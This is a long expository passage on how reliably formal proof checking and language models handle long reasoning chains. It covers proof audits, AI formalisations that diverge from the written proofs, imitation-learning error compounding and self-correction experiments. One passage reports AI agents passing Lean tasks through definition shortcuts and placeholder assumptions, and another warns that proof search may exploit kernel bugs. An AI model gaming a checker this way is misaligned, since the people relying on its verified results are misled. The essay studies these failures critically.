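In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, meaning it can be built up from groups in which the order of combining elements makes no difference. Their proof took 255 pages, and the classification of finite simple groups depends on it. Georges Gonthier and his team completed a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq in 2012, after six years of work. They worked from two later books that simplified the original argument. The mistakes they found in the books were small and repairable.

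Many specialists had studied that proof for decades, so an audit was unlikely to find much. The Liquid Tensor Experiment tested a proof that hardly anyone had read. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, and Dustin Clausen had worked out a theorem about "liquid" vector spaces, which let mathematicians apply algebraic tools to analysis. In December 2020 Scholze asked for a formal check because he had lingering doubts and suspected that nobody else had dared to go through the details. A group led by Johan Commelin verified the part that most worried Scholze within six months, and the whole theorem by July 2022.

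Scholze reported that the proof was correct apart from the usual slight imprecisions, but that one of them had worried him. The argument had overlooked that a set of sizes may have a greatest lower bound that is not in the set. The numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, for example, get as close to zero as you like, but none of them is zero. Scholze thought a human checker would probably have missed this. One lemma also had a faulty hypothesis. Both errors were quick to fix, but the proof leaves little room to change its constants, and he thought a larger change to them might have made it fail.

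| Audit | Trivial slips | Repairable gaps | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | Surplus graphs, minor errata | A missing argument, a bug in the graph program | None in the main theorem |
| Feit–Thompson theorem | Small mistakes in the two books | Small gaps in the two books | None in the main theorem |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | Slight imprecisions | The unattained lower bound | A lemma with a faulty hypothesis, but the main theorem is true |

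Formalisation confirmed all three main theorems. This is only weak evidence about theorems in general, since even if just 37% of such theorems were true, all three would be true about 5% of the time. Formalisers also choose theorems they already believe, because few people would spend years on one they doubted.

The audits may understate the errors in the original proofs. Gonthier's team worked from books published decades after Feit and Thompson's paper, and Hales rewrote much of his argument before his collaborators formalised it. The kernel could not detect any mistakes that these revisions had already removed.

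### Sphere packing in eight dimensions

In 2016, Maryna Viazovska proved that the E8 packing is the densest packing of equal spheres in eight-dimensional space, filling π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes the project to formalise this theorem in Lean, which began in March 2024. By early 2026, the team had about 20,000 lines of code and a blueprint, a detailed plan of the argument for formalisers to follow. Gauss, an AI system built by Math, Inc., then completed the formal proof in five days.

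Gauss increased the code to about 80,000 lines, and a later clean-up cut it to 60,000. Some of its proofs were hundreds of lines long, and others proved trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2. Hariharan and colleagues found the proof easier to generate than to tidy.

This formalisation adds little as an audit of Viazovska's proof. Avigad, whom they quote, writes that the correctness of her result "was never in doubt", and that the participants wanted to understand it better and to build a library for later work. The blueprint also replaced her proof of two inequalities with a later one by Seewoo Lee, a team member. Hariharan and colleagues are still investigating how closely the AI-written code follows the blueprint. If Gauss proved a step differently, the kernel would accept the theorem even if the planned step was wrong.

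### When the formal proof is a different proof

*A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) sets two conditions for a formal proof to count as a check on a written one. The formal statement must adequately represent the theorem, and the formal steps must correspond to the written steps, although the formal proof may split or reorder them.

They illustrate tracking with a flawed proof that there is no largest prime. Suppose N is the largest prime, and let M be one more than the product of all the numbers up to N. No number from 2 to N divides M, so M is prime, which contradicts the assumption. The mistake is the claim that M must be prime. If N is 5, then M is 121, which is 11 × 11. The correct conclusion is only that M has some prime factor larger than N. Lean has a valid proof of the theorem, but that doesn't make the flawed argument valid.

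An AI translator can replace a wrong proof with a correct one while formalizing it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. The chatbot returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who thought the successful check confirmed the original argument would have accepted a wrong proof.

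Bastounis and colleagues' main example is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that one of its systems had shown that solutions can break down in finite time, and released a written proof and a Lean formalisation. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. But Bastounis and colleagues found that the two versions differ. One lemma in the written proof bounds a solution using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the closest Lean version needs five. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

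They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The Lean code can therefore establish the theorem while the written proof still needs ordinary refereeing.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of determining whether any given program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve that problem for every program, but programmers can still prove that particular programs stop. Similarly, a limit on translating every possible text doesn't determine how often a translator will fail on typical papers.

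Formalising a proof by hand is so hard that people have to follow a detailed plan, which gives them some protection against losing track of the original. Their work also leaves many places to compare the two versions. DeDeo and Duede count 17 labelled statements in the written proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture and at least 910 declarations (separately stated definitions and results) in its Lean version. A reader can compare many of these declarations with the written argument without following the code that proves them.

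### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

AI systems can now write proofs faster than people can read them. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, for which its model also formalised every argument in Lean. The release is 249 pages long, according to noze's company blog post *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. But a reader who trusts Lean's kernel needs to check only the formal statements.

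OpenAI's release of 6 October was much larger and less thoroughly checked. It contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation in which an unreleased model attempted about 4,000 problems. The release includes Lean versions of many of the proofs, and Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a formalisation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* relays the company's warning that some of the unformalised results could contain issues. OpenAI promised to publish corrections as new versions and keep the old ones available.

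The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two more relied on. The revisions ranged from updating a citation to repairing proofs and correcting claims. Fakti cites OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts with detecting the sign error.

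Seventeen out of 722 is about 2.4%, but this is only a minimum because the checking took one day. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the majority that nobody had verified in Lean.

A formal check does not make a result valuable. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and leading advocate of Lean, looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to be valuable. A correct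 proof may teach mathematicians nothing they want to know, while Kempe's incorrect proof introduced a method that others could use.

### Statements that mean something else

The kernel can check that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. DeDeo and Duede describe an early attempt to formalise the law of quadratic reciprocity in Isabelle that mistakenly defined "prime" so that no number qualified. Every claim about all primes was then true because there were no primes to serve as counterexamples, so the proof established nothing about real primes.

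A single wrong letter can do similar damage. In the online exchange *Solving (Some) Formal Olympiad Problems*, Bailey and Polu (2022) discuss a problem that OpenAI had formalised with an "f" where it needed a "g", so that a formula meant for one function described another. Such a slip can make the assumptions contradict each other, in which case any conclusion follows. Bailey, a reader of OpenAI's blog post, spotted the mistake.

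AI systems sometimes exploit such weaknesses. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which a group of AI agents passed 34 of 71 Lean tasks through a shortcut in a definition rather than a real proof. In another study it cites, auditors rejected 19 of 44 proofs that Lean had compiled, because they contained a placeholder that tells Lean to assume a result. Placeholders are easy to catch because Lean can list every assumption a proof uses, but a bad definition doesn't appear on that list.

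Mathematicians test definitions on cases where they know the answer. A definition of "prime", for example, should accept 7 and reject 9. Hariharan told DeDeo and Duede that this stress-testing isn't foolproof, and that some bugs appear only when someone tries something very bizarre or very deep. Still, a formal proof leaves people much less to check, because the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof.

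### Bugs in the kernel

A kernel is itself a program, and a fault in it can affect every proof it checks. Some faults, called soundness bugs, let a kernel accept a proof of something false. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) reports that two Lean updates in 2026 fixed soundness bugs that people had found with the help of AI.

One false proof that passed machine checking concerned the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proof, reports that Lean's kernel accepted an invalid AI-generated disproof, and that an independent checker called Nanoda missed the error too. Separately written checkers can fail on the same input, as the programs written by Knight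 and Leveson's students did.

These bugs probably matter little for the older audits, because a mathematician who drops a minus sign is very unlikely to do it in a way that triggers a rare kernel bug. But an AI system that tries thousands of proofs and keeps whatever passes may find such a bug without anyone intending it. A kernel that has been reliable on human proofs may therefore be less reliable on proofs from a system trained to get them accepted.

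### Arguments that nobody can state formally

Before a kernel can check anything, people must agree on the definitions and starting assumptions, which are what they disagree about in most of ethics. Someone could write in Lean that causing needless suffering is wrong, that a certain practice causes needless suffering, and that the practice is therefore wrong. The kernel would accept the inference immediately, but that would not help settle the dispute, which would be about what counts as needless and whether the first premise has exceptions.

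Weatherall and Wolfson quote the mathematician Yuri Manin as saying that readers of a proof are more deeply troubled by wondering what its author means than by being unsure whether it is correct. Mathematicians can usually settle the meaning with a better definition, which they can test on cases they agree about, such as 7 being prime. Philosophers also test definitions on examples, but if a definition of fairness gives an unwelcome answer in some case, one philosopher may reject the definition while another changes their mind about the case.

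Weatherall and Wolfson also argue that logicians designed formal systems to capture reasoning that mathematicians already accepted. If so, that would help explain why sound mathematical proofs can usually be made formal. Ethics has no comparably settled body of reasoning for a formal system to capture.

Some ethical questions have a formal part. Kenneth Arrow proved that when voters rank three or more options, no method of combining their rankings into one can satisfy a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Nipkow and others have checked proofs of this theorem with proof assistants. These checks confirm that the conditions conflict, but people still have to decide which one to give up.

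## What a system trained to imitate people would copy, in theory

When no program can check an argument, its reliability depends on the people who make and check it. Christiano's practical proposals replace most of those people with a system that predicts what they would write. Such a system might learn to check arguments as they do, or it might learn only to write arguments that look checked.

### Three things to imitate

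The following short proof shows that 30 divides n⁵ − n for every whole number n. It starts from an identity:

n⁵ − n = (n − 2)(n − 1)n(n + 1)(n + 2) + 5(n − 1)n(n + 1)

The first term is a product of five consecutive numbers, so 5 and 6 both divide it. The second is 5 times a product of three consecutive numbers, and 6 divides that product. So 30 divides both terms.

The notes behind this proof might show that the writer first tried n = 3, 4 and 5, got 240, 1,020 and 3,120, and guessed that 60 always divides the result. Proving this required a factor of 4, which the writer couldn't find when n was even. Getting stuck made them doubt the guess, so they tried n = 2, which gives 30. They crossed out 60, and after another page of failed attempts they found the identity.

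A system could learn to reproduce the finished proof, the notes, or the writer's disposition to notice errors in new situations. If it copied the disposition perfectly, it would respond as the writer would in every situation, including those its own mistakes had created. It would miss the same kinds of errors as the writer. Its per-step error rate ε, detection rate and rate of false correction would equal the writer's, and so would its reliability over any number of steps.

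The finished proof omits both the wrong guess and the repair, so a system trained only on such proofs gets no examples of what people do when they discover that an earlier line is false. The notes show the repair but not the writer's unwritten thoughts, such as why getting stuck made them doubt the guess rather than their own skill.

A system trained on notes could also learn how often people correct themselves without learning which steps need correcting. Suppose a draft of 5,000 steps has five errors, and the writer would fix four of them. A system that rewrote four steps at random would almost certainly spoil four correct ones, leaving nine errors instead of one. Its text would still match the writer's on all but about eight steps.

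### How an imitator drifts

A good driver seldom gets close to the edge of the road, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of steering back. A system trained on the recordings may drift slightly, reach a position that isn't in them, steer badly and drift further. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much these errors can compound.

Let T be the number of steps, and let δ be the average chance per step that the imitator departs from the expert, measured in situations that the expert's own behaviour produces. This rate differs from ε because an imitator that repeats the expert's mistake has not departed from the expert. Assume that a bad step loses at most one point and that, in the worst case, every step after the first departure is bad.

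The chance that the imitator has departed by step t is at most the sum of the chances up to that step. If the chance is δ at every step, the expected cost is therefore at most

δ + 2δ + 3δ + … + Tδ = δT(T + 1)/2

which is about half of T²δ. The cost can be higher if the departures come early. With the same average δ, all the risk could fall on the first step, where the chance of departing would be Tδ. The imitator would then lose all T steps with that probability, at an expected cost of T²δ. No arrangement is worse, so the imitator's cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²δ.

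The table shows the average cost for an imitator that departs from the expert once in 10,000 steps:

| Steps | Each departure costs one step | Each departure costs ten steps | The imitator never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 48 |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 5 | 1,066 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 3,679 |

In the last column, the number of lost steps at first grows almost a hundredfold when the chain gets ten times longer. The growth slows later because the imitator can't lose more steps than the chain has.

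Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that for some problems the cost really does grow with the square of T. They cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a predictor errs with probability δ when it sees the correct previous output. When it has to rely on its own previous output, the expected number of mistakes is

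T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2δ)^(T+1))/(4δ) + 1/2

With δ at one in 10,000 and T at 5,000, the formula gives about 920 mistakes, compared with half a mistake if someone supplied the correct output each time. The formula also describes von Neumann's memory loop, in which a flipped signal stays wrong until another accident flips it back.

### Expert corrections in the learner's own situations

Ross and colleagues' remedy is to train the system on the situations it gets itself into. Their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

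1. The expert performs the task, and the system learns from the recording.
2. The system performs the task while the researchers record every situation it reaches.
3. The expert states what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. The researchers add these answers to the earlier data, retrain the system on everything, and return to step 2.

For the proof about n⁵ − n, the system would write its own attempt, and a mathematician would state the right next step at each point. If the system had just claimed that 60 always divides n⁵ − n, the right next step would be to withdraw the claim. The training data would then contain the system's own errors and a careful person's responses to them.

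Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is at most uTδ, where δ is the rate at which the system departs from the expert in situations the system itself reaches, and u is the most that one departure can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the table, u is one in the second column and ten in the third. DAgger finds a system that meets this bound, up to a small constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, provided some system of the chosen type can match the expert's answers in all the collected situations.

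Linear growth therefore depends on both the expert and the system. If even the expert couldn't recover from a departure, u would be as large as T and growth would be quadratic again. If the expert could recover but the system had never learned how, δ would be high in the situations where recovery matters. Mathematicians can often repair a wrong step once they notice it, so u may be small for them, but it would be large for an error like Kapranov and Voevodsky's, which they took 15 years to accept.

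DAgger takes a lot of expert time. Ross and colleagues tested it on two video games, and it did better than earlier methods. The expert was a person steering a kart in one game and a planning program playing Super Mario Bros. in the other. For long arguments, the expert would have to read and understand each of the system's attempts. Christiano's scheme, in which a person answers 1% of the questions and the machine predicts the person's answers to the rest, resembles DAgger because the questions come from actual use. But if the machine departed from the person's answers once in 10,000 steps, a random 1% sample would include the step right after a departure only about once in a million steps.

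### When the quadratic growth disappears

The bound T²δ treats δ as given. In practice δ depends on the training data, and longer recordings contain more evidence about how the expert behaves.

Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and researchers have n recordings of T steps each. A system that departs from the expert with probability δ at each step would match every recording with probability (1 − δ)^(nT). With 1,000 recordings of 5,000 steps, a system that departs once in 10,000 steps has practically no chance of matching them all. Only systems with a δ of around one in five million or lower are likely to. Even if such a system never recovers from an error, its average loss is at most T²δ, or about five steps out of 5,000. Since this δ is proportional to 1/(nT), the bound grows like T/n instead of T².

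Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove a general version of this result. It applies to systems trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a system according to how little probability it gave to what the expert did. Developers normally train language models this way. The extra cost is at most

8R × log(2N/p)/n

with probability at least 1 − p, where N is the number of candidate systems and R is the largest total reward. If every step can earn a point, R equals T and the growth is linear. N appears because some bad candidates will match the recordings by luck if there are enough of them.

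The proof compares whole recordings rather than single steps. The expert and the imitator follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever is in control. Training on the expert's path therefore also limits how often the imitator will leave it. Foster and colleagues show that, in this setting, no method that uses the expert's corrections, such as DAgger, can do better in general.

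Three conditions limit what this means for human reasoning:

- The system must use the same parameters at every step. Language models do. If each step had its own separate parameters, the cost could still grow with the square of T.
- The expert must be deterministic. If the expert's choices vary at random, one mismatch doesn't rule out a candidate, and the number of recordings needed can grow with the square of T. A condition similar to a small u restores linear growth.
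- One of the candidates must reproduce the expert exactly.

People don't satisfy the second condition, because a mathematician who wrote the same proof twice would word it differently. Much of what guides people is also never written down, so its effects look random in the text the system learns from.

The last condition is doubtful for finished text. A system that learns from published proofs imitates an imaginary expert who writes each line correctly in a single pass. No real mathematician works like this, and it's far from clear that any system of practical size could. Foster and colleagues found that performance depended little on length in experiments with a simulated walker, an Atari game and simple text generation, but they warn that practical problems such as the lack of an exact match could still favour expert corrections.

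### Errors that grow and errors that fade

In the worst case, every departure ruins everything after it, but some procedures shrink an earlier error at each step. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, measure which happens. For each pair of steps, they calculate how strongly a small change in the earlier one can change the later one. They multiply these sensitivities along each path from a step to the end of the chain, then add up the products. The total over all steps is the error amplification factor.

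In a simple chain where each step depends only on the one before, a sensitivity of 1.1 multiplies an error by 117 over 50 steps. A sensitivity of 0.9 reduces it to about 0.5% of its original size. At 0.9, new errors of equal size at every step would add up to at most ten times a single error, no matter how long the chain.

Li and colleagues prove that a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can learn a procedure of the second kind. They trained it to imitate gradient descent, which improves an estimate by repeatedly moving it in the direction that reduces the error. Gradient descent corrects itself because the next step still moves a slightly wrong estimate towards the right answer. The trained network also corrected itself, and its final error approached zero over long runs. An imitator can therefore learn to correct itself without seeing labelled mistakes,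 if the procedure it copies treats wrong and right intermediate results the same way.

In most proofs, someone who builds on a false lemma doesn't automatically get closer to the truth with the next inference. When Li and colleagues trained language models with one to two billion parameters on graph algorithms such as finding shortest paths, the models' errors grew faster than linearly over one to six steps. The calculated bound followed this growth, but it was about eight times the actual loss for one model and 100,000 to a million times for two others, so it is more useful for comparing training methods than for predicting how often a long argument will fail. The analysis also assumes that errors are small changes, which a false lemma is not.

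### LeCun's argument that language models must diverge

An autoregressive model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and takes each token it has written as input for the next. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that such models are "doomed". In his slides for the talk *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, 2025), he supposes that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which falls exponentially as n grows. He concludes that this can't be fixed without a major redesign. He makes the same argument in the slides for LeCun (2024).

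This is the compounding formula again. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun calls its assumption of independence "a very strong assumption". But the argument depends even more on the assumption that nobody corrects errors. LeCun pictures the correct answers as a subtree within the tree of all possible texts, and a text that has left the subtree can't get back in. That is true by definition if a correct answer can't contain any wrong tokens. But if a correct answer only has to reach the right conclusion, the subtree also includes texts in which the writer makes a mistake, points it out and corrects it.

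A commenter on the essay *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* objects that language models writing out their reasoning sometimes reach a wrong answer and then revise it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, agrees that the algebra is sound and that the open question is whether errors in real systems are independent and unrecoverable.

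Suppose a reasoner on the right track goes wrong with probability e at each step, and one on the wrong track returns with probability r. By Peijnenburg and Atkinson's formula, the chance of being on the right track settles over a long chain at

r/(e + r)

When e is one in 1,000, it is 99% if r is one in ten and 50% if r is also one in 1,000. It is zero if r is zero, as LeCun says. Experiments on whether models correct their own errors are in effect attempts to measure r. The roughly constant failure rates that researchers have fitted to AI agents don't show whether the agents correct their errors, because errors that survive correction could also occur at a constant rate.

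In the interview, Lex Fridman suggested that a model might tend towards the truth because true statements are common in its training data. LeCun replied that training can cover perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but only a tiny fraction of all possible inputs, and that a model will produce nonsense when given inputs far outside that fraction. This is a better argument than the formula because it explains why r might be low. A model's own mistakes can lead it to inputs unlike anything in its training data.

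Another commenter argues that this must happen. If a model's predictions differ from human writing by a small fixed amount per token, then as the text gets longer, the probability that a person would have written it shrinks exponentially relative to typical human text of the same length. The essay replies that a text can be very unlike what one person would have written and still make sense, as another person's writing does. Both can be right, because a model's text may differ from human text harmlessly, but if it differs because of a mistake, the model's training may include few examples of what to do next.

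### The missing record of corrections

*Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes an example in which a model imitating chess books writes that a queen was captured when it is still on the board. Chess books don't contain that kind of mistake, so they have no examples of an author recovering from it. The model continues as if the queen were gone, and its next moves make less and less sense.

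The commenter who gives this example blames imitation, not the autoregressive design. If the training data contained many of the model's own mistakes followed by corrections, the model would learn to return to sensible text. To create this data, people would have to insert model-written passages into books and write the corrections, as in DAgger. The commenter expects this to require many times more text than the internet contains.

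That estimate assumes that each kind of mistake needs its own examples. The essay suggests that a model might only need to learn to correct small deviations, which would stop mistakes before they grew. People also describe their own thinking, so ordinary text may reveal enough about how they reason for a model to infer the rest. The essay calls this speculative and gives no example of it happening.

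The written record contains some corrections. Heawood explained where Kempe's proof failed, Bergman's reviews pointed out errors in new papers, and people correct one another in online discussions every day. But these corrections usually come from someone else, after the author has committed to the result. Authors probably catch most of their own errors before publication, and they usually leave no record of them. A system trained on this record might learn to criticise completed arguments, including its own, but it is less likely to learn to stop in the middle of a derivation because something seems odd.

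### What it takes to predict polished text

Missing drafts also make text harder to predict, which could require a system to do more than imitate. In the 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. His example is a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Anyone can write such an entry by choosing two primes and multiplying them. To predict the primes from the product alone, a system would have to factorise it, which is far harder for large numbers.

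The proof about n⁵ − n has the same structure on a small scale. Its writer found the identity after a page of failed attempts, but it appears in the first line of the finished proof. To predict that line reliably, a system would have to know the identity already or work it out without writing anything down. Training on finished proofs therefore rewards a system for finding in one pass what the writer found by trial and error. A system that succeeded might make fewer first-draft errors than the people it learned from.

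But training that rewards an ability doesn't guarantee that a system will acquire it. Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to factorise large numbers. A system that can't work out a mathematical identity can still lower its training loss by putting the right symbols in plausible places. It would then write false identities in the confident style of a finished proof.

A lower ε also doesn't imply a higher detection rate. A system that learned only from flawless proofs might write very good first drafts and still be unable to find and fix the errors in a bad one. If it never recovered from its errors, it would probably fail in a chain of 100,000 steps, even if it made only one error per 100,000 steps on average.

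### Learning over weeks and months

People who work on a problem for months also learn new techniques, discover which of their hunches tend to fail, and get better at spotting errors common in the subject. An imitator that copied how a person behaves on the first day might not copy how that person would reason after a year.

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it can keep later discoveries only in the text it can see while it works. Sceptics accept that a model working this way can reproduce how people work something out over seconds or minutes, but doubt that it can reproduce the understanding people build over weeks.

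The sceptics illustrate their doubt with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and adjusting its parameters after the games. Copying how AlphaZero plays at one point in its training is fairly easy. If researchers recorded its progress from beginner to grandmaster and trained another network on all the recordings, the sceptics expect that this network could play like a grandmaster but could not, with its parameters fixed, keep improving to far beyond human level. To do that, it would have to carry out AlphaZero's learning process internally, and they think the only realistic way to get that process is to build it deliberately.

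One reply is that a language model could write the process out. It could list possible moves, evaluate the resulting positions, and record better estimates for later use, much as a person keeps notes. Another is that imitating a person faithfully includes imitating how they learn, so better methods may eventually reproduce learning over longer periods. Neither reply is backed by a demonstration. If developers instead add a separate learning method that keeps changing the parameters, the system may keep improving, but it will no longer be purely an imitation. What the original person did would then be weaker evidence of how the system will reason later.

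This objection matters most for Christiano's first proposal, which relies on a single long-lived thinker. A system imitating Hugh in HCH would not have to reproduce months of learning. But the copies of Hugh would have to pass on everything they learned as written answers, and a person may not be able to absorb much of it in a day.

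## Experiments on error correction in language models

A long chain of reasoning can stay sound if the reasoner often recovers from errors. Experiments on language models can measure how often this happens, but the rate depends heavily on the model's training.

### Imitation and reinforcement

A base model has only learned to predict the next token of existing text, so it is the closest thing to a pure imitator. Developers usually turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it on sample answers and on people's preferences between answers. To make a reasoning model, they also let the model attempt problems with checkable answers and reinforce whatever it wrote when the answer was right. Reasoning models normally write out a long stretch of working, called thinking, before they answer.

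Only experiments on base models directly test whether a model can learn to correct itself just by imitating people. A reasoning model that corrects itself may have learned to do so from the rewards used in its training. Most experiments have used instruction-tuned or reasoning models. Even base models are an imperfect test, since their training data may include text written by other models.

### Asking a model to check its answer

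In an influential early paper, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that models could not reliably correct their reasoning unless something outside the model indicated whether an answer was right. That information helps because it lets a system revise only its wrong answers and avoid changing correct ones.

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older instruction-tuned models 500 of the more complex problems from a set of grade-school word problems. For each problem a model got wrong, Li tested separately whether the model could recognise that its answer was wrong and whether it could fix the answer when asked to check.

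| Model | Wrong answers | Recognised as wrong | Fixed after checking | Share of right answers it could spoil before checking did harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 5 (17%) | 1.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 168 | 82% | 45 (27%) | 13.6% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 148 | 10% | 43 (29%) | 12.2% |

The last column is calculated from the others. DeepSeek-Chat fixed five answers and had 470 right ones, so checking every answer would lower its accuracy if it made more than five of those wrong. Li did not ask the models to check right answers, so their actual rates of false correction are unknown. GPT-3.5-Turbo may even have scored high for recognising errors because it tends to call any answer wrong.

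Claude-3-Haiku identified only 15 of its wrong answers but fixed 43. This is possible because a model that solves a problem again may replace a wrong answer without identifying it as wrong.

Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder to fix. This is plausible, but DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors, and its margin of error overlaps with those of the other two models. The models also classified their own errors, perhaps poorly.

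### The same error from the user and from the model

People judge an argument more critically if they think someone else wrote it, and language models show a similar difference. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own answer, then let the model continue. A model that corrects the error in the user's message evidently has the information it needs to correct the same error in its own answer.

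Tsui defines the blind spot as the proportional drop in a model's success rate when an error is in its own answer rather than the user's message. A model that reaches the right result in 80% of cases when the error is the user's, but 20% when it is the model's own, has a blind spot of 1 − 20/80, or 75%. The tests included 286 trivial questions, 1,313 grade-school problems with inserted errors, and 448 solutions with errors that models had actually made. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. For Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, it was 41.4%.

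Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode off went from 4.5% accuracy to 79.3%, not far below the 89.4% it achieved with thinking on. The models could correct these errors but seldom did so unprompted. However, every test contained an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to change a right answer to a wrong one.

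Tsui also measured how the internal activity of two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, differed between the user's errors and their own. Shifting the activity towards the pattern for a user's error made the models correct themselves more often. Adding "Wait" barely changed the activity in that direction, so it probably works in some other way.

The blind spot matters much less for errors that models make naturally. When Tsui took errors that models had left in their own answers and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may not have known enough to catch the rest. In HCH, each copy receives the other copies' answers from outside, which should help it catch errors that a fresh reader would notice. But the benefit could be small if the copies were language models like these.

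### Errors that lead to more errors

A model's errors can also make its later steps less reliable. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of 100 common words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models were right on the first turn.

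The best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test, run without thinking, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant error rate of 1% per turn, it would have had a 50% chance of completing 69. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The decline in accuracy therefore reflects new errors rather than old ones carried forward.

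The decline could have come from the text getting longer or from the errors in it. To separate these causes, the researchers rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as that share rose. Very large models that did not use thinking, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfectly accurate after an error-free history but were still less accurate after one with errors.

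Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suspect that it comes from training models to predict text. A writer who has already made ten mistakes in a calculation will probably make another, so a model trained to imitate people may treat its own errors as evidence that the writer is careless, and then make more of them.

Qwen3 models with thinking on did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern of the earlier text. But the system also hid their reasoning from earlier turns, which could have reduced the influence of past mistakes. In either case, the scores show only that errors stopped causing new ones, since a model could get full marks by adding correctly to a wrong total for a hundred turns.

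The researchers tried several remedies:

- They told models to recheck the total at every turn. Gemma3 models improved at first but ran out of room for text sooner. Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the recheck.
- They took a majority vote among several answers at each turn, which helped only slightly.
- They showed the model only the most recent turns. This helped much more, but it works only if those turns contain everything the model needs.

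Adding numbers is an artificial task, so Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed attempts at three more realistic tests for AI agents. They judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures on the respective tests involved something like self-conditioning, such as an agent repeating an action that had already failed. These judgments were subjective, and one can't tell from the records whether the agents would have succeeded with fewer errors in their history.

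### What base models learn from text

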